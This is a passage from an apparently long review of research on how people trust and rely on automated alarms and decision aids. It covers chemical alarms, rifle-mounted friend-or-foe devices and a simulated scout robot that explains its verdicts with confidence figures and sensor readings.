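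The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. The students worked in four groups of eight. One group had no aid. The second had a perfect aid, which spoke a word aloud at all 40 of these failures and at no other time. The third group's aid also caught all 40 failures, but it gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters later dropped one student from this fourth group for very poor tracking.

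Both faulty aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. With the false-alarm-prone aid, 56% of alarms were right and silence was always right. With the miss-prone aid, alarms were always right and silence was right 56% of the time. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of failures by student and aid together (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
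| Agreed with a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a miss | – | – | – | 5% |
| Seconds to respond after a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Students with the miss-prone aid also scored below the unaided group, but that difference could be due to chance.

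The agreement rates show that students in the false-alarm group erred mainly by accepting false alarms. They reported 93% of the real failures, so they rarely ignored a true alarm, but they also accepted about 11 of the 32 false ones, which made their own false alarm rate about 30%. Those two rates give a d′ of about 2.0, close to the measured 2.04. Students in the miss group caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed, but they also reported a failure on 18% of normal trials.

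So the false-alarm group's detection score fell mainly because students believed false alarms, unlike the villagers in the fable, who ignored a true one. Dixon and colleagues treat the 35% as a sign of low compliance, since the students rejected most of the false alarms. But students with the perfect aid wrongly reported a failure on only 7% of normal trials, so a false alarm made that mistake about five times as likely. The cry-wolf effect appears in the response times. Students who were used to false alarms took four times as long to answer a true one, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Misses did not slow responses to true alarms in this way.

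The experimenters measured reliance by the tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. It was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss group, a difference that chance could explain. The technical report gives 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but its text describes the perfect aid as possibly better than no aid. Lower error is better, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, the false-alarm group tracked worse than the perfect-aid and no-aid groups.

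### Why false alarms reduced reliance too

The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why they didn't. One is that alarms interrupted them more often, since they heard 72 and the miss group heard eight.

Another possible explanation is that false alarms are more obvious. A student who checks the gauge discovers a false alarm at once, but may not notice a miss until the trial ends. Frequent false alarms could therefore make the aid seem unreliable even when it gives no alarm. An experiment by Madhavan and colleagues supports this explanation. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that the experiment found misses and false alarms damaged trust similarly when both were easy to spot.

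The students may also have read the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. An alarm sounded on nine trials in ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and the gauge took effort to read, so looking early made sense. The result was the same on trials without an alarm, but students couldn't know at the start which trials those would be. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the group responded slowly, and preparation should have made it faster. Some of the apparent loss of reliance may still be preparation, which people would have no reason to do with a detector that stays silent for days.

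A later experiment from Meyer's own group found the same lopsided pattern. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), how often alarms were right affected both compliance and reliance, but how often silence was right did not affect compliance. The paper calls the two "separate, but related, forms of trust". *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) disputes that they are two forms of trust. In its data, loss of trust explained why false alarms reduced compliance but did not seem to explain why misses reduced reliance. People with a miss-prone aid may keep looking because looking improves their results, whatever they feel about the aid.

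### What changes when nobody can see the gauge

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. That conclusion depends heavily on the gauge. Students in the miss group did well because they could see from it that something was wrong. A soldier outside a closed building cannot see the threat inside.

Suppose the two aids were scout robots reporting on 80 buildings, half of them dangerous, and the team had to follow every report. As in the simulated town, putting on protective gear takes one minute, and walking into a threat without it adds an illustrative 20 minutes. The false-alarm-prone robot would send the team into its gear 72 times, for a total of 72 minutes. The miss-prone robot would send it into gear only eight times, but the team would walk unprotected into 32 threats, for a total of 648 minutes, nine times as long. The difference would be even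 larger if a death counted as more than 20 minutes.

The experiment also had far more threats than most real missions. If only one building in 100 were dangerous, about 1% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms would be right, compared with 56% in the laboratory. People would probably ignore it or turn it off, as some soldiers did with the M8A1. But rare threats would hurt users of the miss-prone aid too. The students kept reading the gauge because failures were common. With one dangerous building in 100, the miss-prone aid would miss a threat about once in 125 buildings, and few people would keep checking the gauge for that.

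A miss in the experiment led to a red flash on the screen and perhaps a smaller bonus. Several researchers expect real consequences to change how people judge the two errors. According to the train study, people may judge misses more harshly because a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm may only delay a train. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, made the same prediction about drivers and designed a driving test that deducts five points whenever the emergency brake has to activate. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied the same comparison with a simulated drone that has to avoid collisions.

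### Checking an alarm before acting on it

The students in the false-alarm group often checked an alarm against the gauge before obeying or ignoring it, a practice researchers call cross-checking. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, published in 2014, that show how much this option matters. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm of fixed sensitivity. The experimenters varied how often faults occurred, so that the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

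When participants could not check alarms, many ignored nearly all of them if half or fewer were right. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But when the experimenters made the other task harder, participants went back to ignoring alarms. The Fox crews of 1991 could also check alarms with a second test, but some skipped it while driving with a convoy.

Whether a check is worth the time depends on the alarm's predictive value, p. Suppose a check takes time k, is always right and exposes nobody to danger, and putting on the gear takes time c. Checking first takes k + pc on average, because the gear is needed only if the threat is real. Checking is therefore better than gearing up at once when k is less than (1 − p)c. It must also be better than ignoring the alarm, which requires k to be less than p(L − c), where L is the loss from meeting the threat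 unprotected, expressed as time. If the gear takes a minute to put on, a check is worth up to 55 seconds when 8% of alarms are right, but only about 19 seconds when 69% are right.

People seem to follow this logic roughly. Schuler combined 22 studies in which participants did two tasks at once. As alarms became more reliable, people checked fewer of them and obeyed more without checking. The same was true of silence, and the slopes for obeying (0.74 for alarms and 0.89 for silence) did not differ reliably. People switched from mostly checking to mostly obeying when about 70% of alarms, or about 60% of silences, were right. These switching points are uncertain because only three of the studies reported how often people checked alarms, and only two how often they checked silences.

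In a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler reviews, people reacted about equally to proportional increases in false alarms and misses. Unchecked compliance with alarms fell by about a quarter when the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%. Unchecked reliance on silence fell by the same amount when the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. In percentage points, people seem much more sensitive to misses, because a 5-point rise in wrong silences had the same effect as a 20-point rise in wrong alarms.

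When checking is impossible, the cost-loss rule gives the same answer for every alarm with the same predictive value, so people should obey all of them or none. Many don't, and a common habit is probability matching, which means obeying about 70% of alarms if 70% are right. Someone who picks those alarms at random will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for someone who obeys every alarm.

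### Marked tanks and marked houses

Augmented reality lets a machine place its report directly over what a soldier sees, which makes checking quick. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested this kind of display for the US Army. The 140 participants were students and online workers, not soldiers. They had unlimited time to search still pictures of grassland and click on every tank. Small tank icons hovered over the places where the system had "detected" a tank. In half of the conditions the system's errors were misses (tanks with no icon), and in the other half they were false alarms (icons over houses). The system marked between 25% and 100% of the items correctly.

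False alarms did more harm than misses. Participants who saw false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as participants in the miss group, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a few false icons made people miss more tanks than they did with no icons, although every real tank in their pictures had an icon. Missing icons never made people less accurate than they were with no icons. Errors about distant objects did the most damage, because people found those objects harder to check.

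Again contrary to the fable, the more false icons there were, the more readily people accepted them. They also spent less time on each picture. Monfort and colleagues suspect that people gave up trying, but another possible reason is that they had fewer tanks to click on, which takes less time even for someone who is trying hard. At the lowest reliability, the false-alarm group had only nine real tanks to find over nine pictures, while the miss group had 36.

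Participants in both groups rated their trust in the system about the same, so they probably did not notice how much the false icons were hurting their performance. This matters because some newer sensors let soldiers adjust the threshold. A soldier who is afraid of missing a tank will lower it, and may then miss more tanks. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far users can lower the threshold, or teaching them about the risk.

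A lower threshold does not always make people perform worse. Wickens and Colcombe gave 12 student pilots a collision alert with ten misses and ten false alarms, and another 12 an alert with four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with more false alarms detected conflicts much better (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and flew more accurately. The second alert was slightly more sensitive, but not enough to explain the gap, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully account for it. They suggest that pilots who responded later had more time to see how a conflict was developing.

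At the lower threshold, about 70% of the alarms were correct, compared with 56% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, so people may tolerate a moderate number of false alarms but not a large one. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result where threats are rare and most alarms are false. The evidence is also less consistent than their paper suggests. In a dissertation on the same kind of alert, Colcombe found that higher false alarm rates made pilots' tracking and working memory worse.

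### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the evidence barely crosses the threshold or far exceeds it. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels for weaker and stronger evidence.

Two alarm levels could give a teammate more information from the same sensor. Suppose the detector that gave 9 true alarms and 99 false ones in the quiet town now gives a red alarm if the reading also passes the strictest threshold, and an amber one otherwise. The red alarms include 5 of the true ones and about 5 of the false ones, so about half are right. The amber alarms include the other 4 true ones and 94 false ones, so 4% are right. A teammate who should wear gear when the chance of danger is above 5% would put it on for red but not for amber.

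Experiments have found less benefit than this suggests. Sorkin and colleagues tested a four-level alarm in 1988 on six students, who did roughly 8,000 trials. It helped them only when their other task was difficult. But in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, pilots did worse with three levels than with two when the tracking task was difficult. The extra level also made tracking slightly worse in their first experiment. Colcombe found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by a lower threshold.

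The graded alert that Wickens and Colcombe used had little chance of helping, however. In the first experiment, its top level was right 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary alarm, and silence was wrong about as often in both versions. Its middle level, a spoken "traffic traffic" or an amber border, was right 48% of the time. About half of all the aircraft were real conflicts, so pilots who got it learned almost nothing about whether a conflict was coming, but still had to deal with an interruption.

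Results from search tasks are mixed too. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that showing likelihood improved the accuracy of a visual search when people had no other task. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues tested a visual likelihood alarm on people looking for possible enemy submarines in a radar simulation. The alarm changed where they looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

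## Rifle-mounted friend-or-foe aids and stated reliability

Armies have developed rifle-mounted friend-or-foe aids that give only two answers, one of which covers several quite different situations. A graded alarm has the opposite fault, because it splits one answer into several.

After friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army looked for devices to help troops recognise their own side before shooting. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes the device meant for infantry, which consists of a laser on the rifle, called the interrogator, and a radio transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The shooter aims at a figure and triggers the laser, which sends a coded query. If a working transponder picks up the query, it sends back a coded reply and the shooter gets the answer "friend". If no valid reply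 arrives, the answer is "unknown".

A "friend" reading is almost always right, because only a transponder with the current code should be able to produce it. An enemy might fake the signal, so Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, recommend encrypting it and changing the key often. An "unknown" reading is much less informative, because the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend. A friend can show as "unknown" if their transponder is missing, damaged or out of battery, or if dust or a wall blocks the signal.

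Unlike silence from a chemical detector, which is reassuring, silence from a rifle-mounted friend-or-foe aid is alarming, and a soldier who treats it as an alarm may kill a comrade. This mistake is easy to make because the phrase "friend or foe" suggests only two possibilities, and a soldier aiming at someone can only shoot or not. Even Bryant and Smith label the unlit lamp on their simulated rifle "not-a-friend". That label was accurate in their simulation because every friend had a working transponder, but it would not be accurate on a real device.

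### How often "unknown" means "enemy"

Suppose a soldier might query F friends, C civilians and E enemies, and a share w of the friends have transponders that reply. The device will answer "unknown" for all the civilians, all the enemies and the remaining friends. The probability that an "unknown" is an enemy is therefore

E / [(1 − w)F + C + E].

The table applies this to the firing range Kogler used, which had five friendly and ten enemy targets, and to a street with figures chosen for illustration.

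| Setting | Friends who reply | "Unknown" is a friend | "Unknown" is a civilian | "Unknown" is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range: 5 friends, 10 enemies | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Range: 5 friends, 10 enemies | 60% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Street: 50 friends, 40 civilians, 10 enemies | 99% | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Street: 50 friends, 40 civilians, 10 enemies | 60% | 29% | 57% | 14% |

On the street, four out of five "unknowns" are not enemies, even when the equipment works almost perfectly. Better transponders protect friends but not civilians, who don't carry them.

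The table also shows that a shooter can learn little from a single reliability figure. Kogler called the aid in the second row "60% reliable" because it recognised three of the five friends. But its "friend" answers were always right, and 83% of its "unknowns" were enemies. If "unknown" counts as "enemy", the aid was right about 13 of the 15 targets, or 87%. A shooter who hears "60%" could reasonably conclude that 40% of the "unknowns" are friends, when the true share is 17%.

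### Live fire with a faulty aid

Kogler tested a rifle-mounted friend-or-foe aid for a master's thesis at Virginia Tech. In autumn 2002, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away on an Army range in Maryland. Friendly targets wore the standard US camouflage and enemy targets wore a tiger-stripe pattern. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless someone hit it first. The soldiers pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

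Each soldier fired without the aid, with a perfect aid and with the 60% aid, and Kogler announced the aid's reliability before each run. The soldiers repeated all three conditions in goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light (2% is roughly as dark as dusk). Across the 12 soldiers, each combination of aid and goggles included 60 friendly targets, and the table shows how many of these they shot at.

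| Light through the goggles | No aid | 60% aid | 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

The aid did not slow the soldiers down. With it, they took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at an enemy, including 1.9 seconds for the query, compared with 3.4 seconds without the aid. In every condition, they failed to engage about one enemy in ten.

Kogler concluded that soldiers in the darkest goggles misused the 60% aid by relying on it and shooting friends that it had labelled "unknown". In a survey after each run, soldiers said they relied more on the aid when they could see less. But the counts suggest that the aid may have done little to change their behaviour in the darkest goggles, where they may have shot at unrecognised friends about as often as they shot at friends when they had no aid. At each light level, the aid labelled 24 of the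 60 friends "unknown", two per run, and no soldier shot at more than two friends in a run. If all the friends they shot at were among those 24, the soldiers shot at 38%, 50% and 71% of the unrecognised friends as the goggles got darker. Without any aid, they had shot at 33%, 37% and 68% of all friends.

So a friend with a dead transponder was in about as much danger as a friend facing a shooter with no aid, or slightly more. A soldier who could barely see had good reason to fire somewhat more readily after hearing "unknown", because 83% of the "unknowns" were enemies, compared with two-thirds of all targets. In this experiment the less reliable aid cut friendly fire by more than half, from 83 friends to 38 over the three light levels, though Kogler warns that such an aid might increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it.

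The result would probably be worse on a street with civilians. The range had no civilians and twice as many enemies as friends, so reading "unknown" as "enemy" was usually correct. Twelve soldiers is also a small sample, and a few of them accounted for many of the friends shot when the soldiers had no aid.

### Misuse and disuse

Researchers use "misuse" to mean following an aid too readily and "disuse" to mean rejecting it too readily. Kogler's experiment followed a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001). In that study, 91 students looked at pictures of military terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had help from an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. (Kogler describes the best aid as 100% reliable.) Misuse was more common than disuse even with the worst aid, and the students were not especially sensitive to the aid's reliability.

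The predominance of misuse doesn't necessarily show bad judgment. Someone who can't make out the soldier at all does best to follow a 75% reliable aid every time, as with alarms that nobody can check, and all of their errors will then count as misuse. The students' insensitivity to reliability is more worrying, since people should give a 60% reliable aid much less weight than a 90% reliable one.

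The soldiers in Kogler's study knew how reliable the aid was. They attributed 31% of their decisions to their own eyesight when the aid was perfect and 42% when it was 60% reliable, but chance could explain the difference.

### Measuring reliance by readiness to shoot

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested more directly whether telling people an aid's reliability helps. Their work at the University of Toronto was part of a Canadian military project that Bryant (2009) summarises in *Combat Identification (15au)*. They used "reliance" to mean the weight a person gives to the aid's answer, whether "friend" or "unknown".

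The team measured the weight people give the aid by response bias, which is a person's general readiness to shoot and is distinct from sensitivity (d′). Counting how often people agree with the aid is a poor measure, because two people may agree simply by looking at the same uniform. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains response bias in terms of a cutoff, which is how much like an enemy a figure must look before the shooter fires. A shooter who uses the aid has a lower cutoff after "unknown" than after "friend", while one who ignores it has the same cutoff after both.

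There is also a best cutoff, which shows whether a person is using the aid too much or too little. Let N be the number of "unknowns" who are not enemies and E the number who are. Let A be the loss from shooting someone who is not an enemy, and B the loss from sparing an enemy. The shooter should fire when the figure's appearance is at least

(N/E) × (A/B)

times as typical of an enemy as of anyone else. On Kogler's range with the 60% aid, N/E is 2/10. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.2, so a soldier should fire even at a figure that looks somewhat more like a friend. A soldier who wrongly thinks that 40% of the "unknowns" are friends will use 40/60, or 0.67, and hold fire too often. On the illustrative street with the same aid, N/E is 60/10, so the figure must look at least six times as typical of an enemy. If shooting a friend or civilian is ten times as bad as sparing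 an enemy, it must look 60 times as typical.

An experimenter can fix A and B by awarding points. Outside the laboratory, a soldier's hesitation alone doesn't show whether the soldier distrusts the aid or dreads killing a comrade. Even in Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, volunteers were so anxious about friendly fire that they became overcautious, and the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress the urgency of stopping the enemy.

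### What telling people the reliability did

The Toronto participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability from experience. Those who thought the aid more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But their beliefs about its reliability were only weakly related to how much they relied on it. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

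Bryant infers that trust links belief to reliance. The weak correlations fit that inference, but they would also be expected if participants' estimates were mostly guesses. Either way, participants could not work out the aid's reliability for themselves, and they used the figure sensibly when they had it.

According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the researchers' questionnaire also asked separately whether people could trust that blue lights indicated soldiers and that red lights indicated "terrorists". The red light presumably meant "unknown". If so, the question encouraged people to mistake "unknown" for "enemy", the misreading that makes these aids dangerous. The researchers were still right to ask about the two lights separately, because a person should trust the blue light almost completely and the red one only as far as local conditions justify.

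Their second experiment changed how participants activated the aid and the form of its feedback, to test whether differences between simulated aids and real prototypes mattered. The changes affected participants' trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it. A designer who only asked users how much they trusted the aid could therefore wrongly expect their behaviour to change.

### Putting the reliability into the display

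A soldier may forget a reliability figure from a briefing, and the figure may change during a mission, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the aid's reliability into the display. They compared a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a continuous proportion. They also compared an integrated display, which combined the aid's answer and its reliability, with one that showed the two separately.

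Participants distinguished enemies from friends better with the degrading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display was integrated. Time pressure may partly explain this. Kogler's targets were visible for three or four seconds, and the query took nearly two of them, which left little time to find a second display and combine it with the first. A symbol that looks faint when the answer is less reliable doesn't require that extra step.

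The Toronto work also identified a more basic requirement for user-activated aids, that the display should confirm activation. Without confirmation, a dark lamp can mean either that nobody replied or that the soldier didn't press the switch properly. If the switch wasn't pressed properly, the dark lamp gives no information about the person in the sights.

### A warning that did not help

Bryant and Smith first had 24 volunteers guard a simulated checkpoint with no aid, with a rifle-mounted aid, and with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids helped the volunteers shoot more of the enemies and fewer of the friendly soldiers, and neither was reliably better.

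In a second experiment, with 24 volunteers, the map lagged 10 seconds behind events. The volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot far more friends than they did with an up-to-date map. Telling them about the delay made no difference.

A person walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in 10 seconds. The map therefore showed a dot on empty ground and nothing where the friend stood, and the volunteers probably took the missing dot to mean an enemy. They had been warned that the dots were old, but they still had to work out where each friend was now. A circle around each dot, showing how far the soldier could have moved, might have spared them that work, though Bryant and Smith did not test one.

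The order of the blocks weakens this result. The warned block always followed the unwarned one, so volunteers may already have noticed the lag or formed habits that the warning came too late to change.

### Whether a figure from trials holds in the field

A reliability figure measured in trials may be wrong in use. Engineers estimated the reliability of the infantry device's hardware at nearly 99%, but Kogler points out that the real figure could be much lower, because allied troops may lack transponders and soldiers may lose parts or run out of power. If one allied soldier in five has no transponder, only 79% of friends will reply (0.8 × 0.99), even though the hardware is as reliable as before. On the illustrative street, 17% of the "unknowns" will then be friends instead of 1%.

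This is a strong objection to giving soldiers one overall figure, but it affects the two answers differently. The reliability of "friend" depends mainly on the codes and equipment, which engineers can test in advance, while the reliability of "unknown" depends on who is in the area and how many friends have working transponders. A commander may know that better than the designer, so the briefing should give the assumption along with the figure. For example, it could say that "friend" is almost certainly right, that "unknown" may be an enemy, a civilian or an allied soldier, and that about a fifth of the allied troops in the area have no transponder.

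The same division suits a scout robot. Its makers can measure how often its chemical sensor detects sarin at a given concentration, but the chance that an area is free of chemical agents when the sensor gives no alarm also depends on which agents the enemy has, as it did with the M8A1 and mustard. A robot that has searched a room and found nobody should report this differently from one whose camera could not see behind the door. Reporting "no threat found" in both cases would repeat the rifle aid's fault.

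Stating the wrong reliability could do more harm than stating none. The Toronto participants followed a stated reliability that was true, and people might follow a false one just as closely. Experience may correct them where errors are easy to see. In a thesis on finding underwater mines with an automatic detector, Knocton found that the number of false alarms shifted the response bias of people who had not been told the false alarm rate. But a soldier who holds fire at an "unknown" may never learn who it was, and one who shoots learns too late to prevent a mistake.

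There is little field evidence on how far soldiers would follow such figures. Bryant's project was to include a field evaluation of how soldiers identify targets, but the researchers could not find a military exercise that allowed enough experimental control. They looked into Bold Quest Plus, an exercise held in Florida in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the relevant human performance. The forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were there to help run the exercise and contributed no data.

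## A simulated town search in which the robot explains its findings

A reliability figure from trials is an average over many reports, but a soldier at a doorway has to act on one report about one building. If a scout robot's software estimates the chance of danger in each building, the robot could include that estimate in every report. Ning Wang, David Pynadath and others at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory used the simulated town described earlier to test whether this helps.

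The simulation runs in a web browser. The protective gear always works, and the person finds out inside each building whether the robot's report was right.

In *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues have the robot scout without supervision so that people can trust its judgment too much or too little. They give the person a separate search to do, so the person can't just watch the robot. They also have mistakes result in lost time or a simulated death, because people will follow even an incompetent robot when little depends on it.

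The designers left out a map that would have coloured safe buildings green and dangerous ones red, and withheld the raw sensor readings, so that people learned about danger only from the robot's messages. This isolates the effect of the messages, but it can't show whether a coloured map with a percentage on each building would have worked as well. In the early design, people could open the robot's camera feed, and the designers treated doing so as a possible sign of distrust. That seems unfair, since a teammate with well-calibrated trust would check the reports they had most reason to doubt.

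### How the robot reaches its verdict

The robot's software treats the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some relevant facts are hidden. Here, the hidden facts are whether a building contains gunmen or dangerous chemicals, and the robot's sensors give only noisy observations of them. The model includes the probability of each sensor reading with and without a threat. The software uses these probabilities to update its belief, its estimate of the chance of a threat.

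Take the camera from the earlier example, which misses 30% of gunmen and gives a false alarm at 10% of the other buildings, in a town where gunmen occupy one building in five. Suppose also that the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 60% of the buildings with gunmen and 10% of those without (all these figures are illustrative). At the doctor's office the chemical sensor detects nothing, which for simplicity rules out chemicals. The camera shows nobody, but the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation. If the two sensors err independently, the software multiplies the probabilities:

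- gunmen inside: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036
- no gunmen inside: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072

The chance of gunmen is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.072), or one in three, so the robot is 67% confident that the office is safe.

The software then chooses the declaration with the higher expected reward, a score that combines the teammate's health, the time spent and progress with the search. If the weights favour speed strongly enough, the robot declares the office safe.

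If the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation instead, the chance of gunmen would have been only 4%, but the teammate would have heard the same verdict. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* that a POMDP's decisions may be optimal yet impenetrable to the people who work with it.

### One report in six forms

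The robot can generate a sentence from each part of its model. For *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote templates that the software fills in with its current estimates. The table adapts these templates to the doctor's office.

| What the message discloses | The robot's message |
|---|---|
| Decision | I think the doctor's office is safe. |
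| Confidence | I am 67% confident about this. |
| Likely outcomes | If you go in without protective gear, you have a 33% chance of injury. |
| Observations | My chemical sensor found nothing and my camera saw no gunmen, but my microphone picked up a suspicious conversation. |
| Sensor error rates | My camera misses armed gunmen 30% of the time. |
| Expected reward | Going in without gear could be dangerous, but it will save you time. |

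The second and third messages give the same number only because every threat in the simulation injures an unprotected visitor. If the office had a 33% chance of containing a chemical that harmed one visitor in ten, the chance of injury would be about 3%. Someone deciding whether to wear protective gear needs to know the chance of injury, while someone certifying the building as clean needs to know the chance that the chemical is present.

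For the expected-reward message, the software calculates separate expected rewards for the teammate's health and for speed, then chooses the wording for each according to whether the value is positive or negative. The teammate learns that gear protects and that it takes time, but not how heavily the robot weighted one against the other. A better idea, from the 2015 design, is for the robot to disclose which goal its decision was most sensitive to, which the software can identify. The robot could say, for example, that it declared the office safe mainly to save time, so a teammate with different priorities would know to be careful.

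### The robot with a faulty camera

The group's two 2016 papers report overlapping experiments with online workers, hardly any of whom had military experience. Each person searched three towns of eight buildings each with the same robot. Some people had a robot that made no mistakes, while others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen. About one in six of the faulty robot's reports was wrong, always because it said "safe" when it should have said "dangerous".

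Wang and colleagues analysed 140 people and six robots. The perfect robot and the faulty one each came in three versions. One gave only its verdict, one added a confidence figure, and one added the readings of all three sensors. The companion paper also covers two robots that reported readings from only the chemical sensor and the camera, for a total of 202 people. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

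| Message | Missions that succeeded | Correct decisions | Reports followed | Right reports followed | Wrong reports followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 52% | 72% | 74% | 78% | 57% |
| With two sensors | 43% | 74% | 77% | 81% | 59% |
| With three sensors | 94% | 87% | 82% | 91% | 34% |
| With confidence | 97% | 92% | 85% | 96% | 28% |

The last two columns are estimates from the other figures. A decision is correct when the person follows a right report or rejects a wrong one. The wrong reports that people followed, as a share of all reports, therefore equal

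(reports followed − correct decisions + error rate) / 2.

For the verdict alone, this is (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) / 2 = 9.5% of all reports, or 57% of the wrong ones. The estimates are rough because a team that had to restart a town may have encountered some of the robot's errors twice.

The confidence figure and the three sensor readings seem to have changed which reports people followed, while chance could explain the differences in how many they followed overall. With the verdict alone, people made correct decisions 72% of the time, although they could have reached 83% by following every report. They had learned to doubt the robot but couldn't tell which reports to doubt. With the confidence figure, they reached 92%, better than the robot could do by itself. Missions improved even more than decisions, because a single death sent the team back to the start of the town.

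Explanations made no significant difference to any measure for people with the perfect robot. Missions succeeded 77% of the time with the verdict alone, 95% with confidence and 92% with three sensors. People already followed 93% of this robot's unexplained reports, so they had less to gain. But each group had only 21 to 30 people, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected. Those who heard confidence figures followed only 88% of the perfect robot's reports, perhaps because a figure below 100% gave them a reason to doubt a correct report.

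Two features of the study weaken the comparison for the faulty robot. The people who heard only the verdict took part in an earlier round than those who got confidence figures or three sensor readings. Also, all 18 people excluded from the larger analysis for incomplete records had been given explanations, and people whose missions were going badly may have been more likely to quit. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of the later groups, but with the faulty robot they analysed only 19 who heard confidence figures and 18 who heard three sensor readings. If everyone missing had failed every mission, the success rates would have been about 74% and 67%, still well above 52%.

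### Why the microphone mattered

*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes the first round of the research as a pilot study. The study compared the robot's verdict alone with an explanation that also reported on two sensors, in 121 people. Those who got the explanation felt they understood the robot better (5.8 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale), but they did not complete more missions or trust the robot's ability more.

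The explanation could help people work out that the camera was faulty, but not what to do about it. The camera detected nobody in empty buildings and in buildings where it had missed a gunman, so a person who distrusted it had to distrust every "safe" report. Wearing gear in every building would have been safe, but the missions had a time limit.

The microphone still worked, and it could pick up an unfriendly conversation where the camera saw nobody. With the illustrative error rates used for the doctor's office, the chance of gunmen is 8% when the camera shows nobody. The microphone splits these buildings into a small group where it picks up an unfriendly conversation and the chance is 33%, and a large group where it doesn't and the chance is 4%. A teammate can then wear gear only in the small group.

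The confidence figure serves the same purpose with a single number. When the sensors disagree, the software's belief moves towards the middle, so its confidence falls. The microphone often contradicted the camera when the faulty robot was wrong, so its wrong reports tended to come with lower confidence. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between giving confidence figures and giving three sensor readings on any of their measures.

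The two messages differ in what people can learn from them. A low confidence figure doesn't identify the bad sensor. The figures also disclosed nothing about how the robot made decisions, yet people who heard them felt they understood it. The 2016 experiments measured only this feeling, so they could not show whether it was justified.

### Cadets who trusted the robot more and understood it less

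*Is It My looks?*, a 2018 paper by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, describes the group's next experiment, which tested understanding directly. In it, 61 cadets at the US Military Academy searched eight towns of 15 buildings each. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every town. In half of the towns it gave only its verdict, and in the other half it also gave its confidence. The researchers told the cadets that each town's robot was new to them. After each town, the cadets had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair. The right answer was the units that processed video and sound.

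| | Verdict alone | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (out of 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

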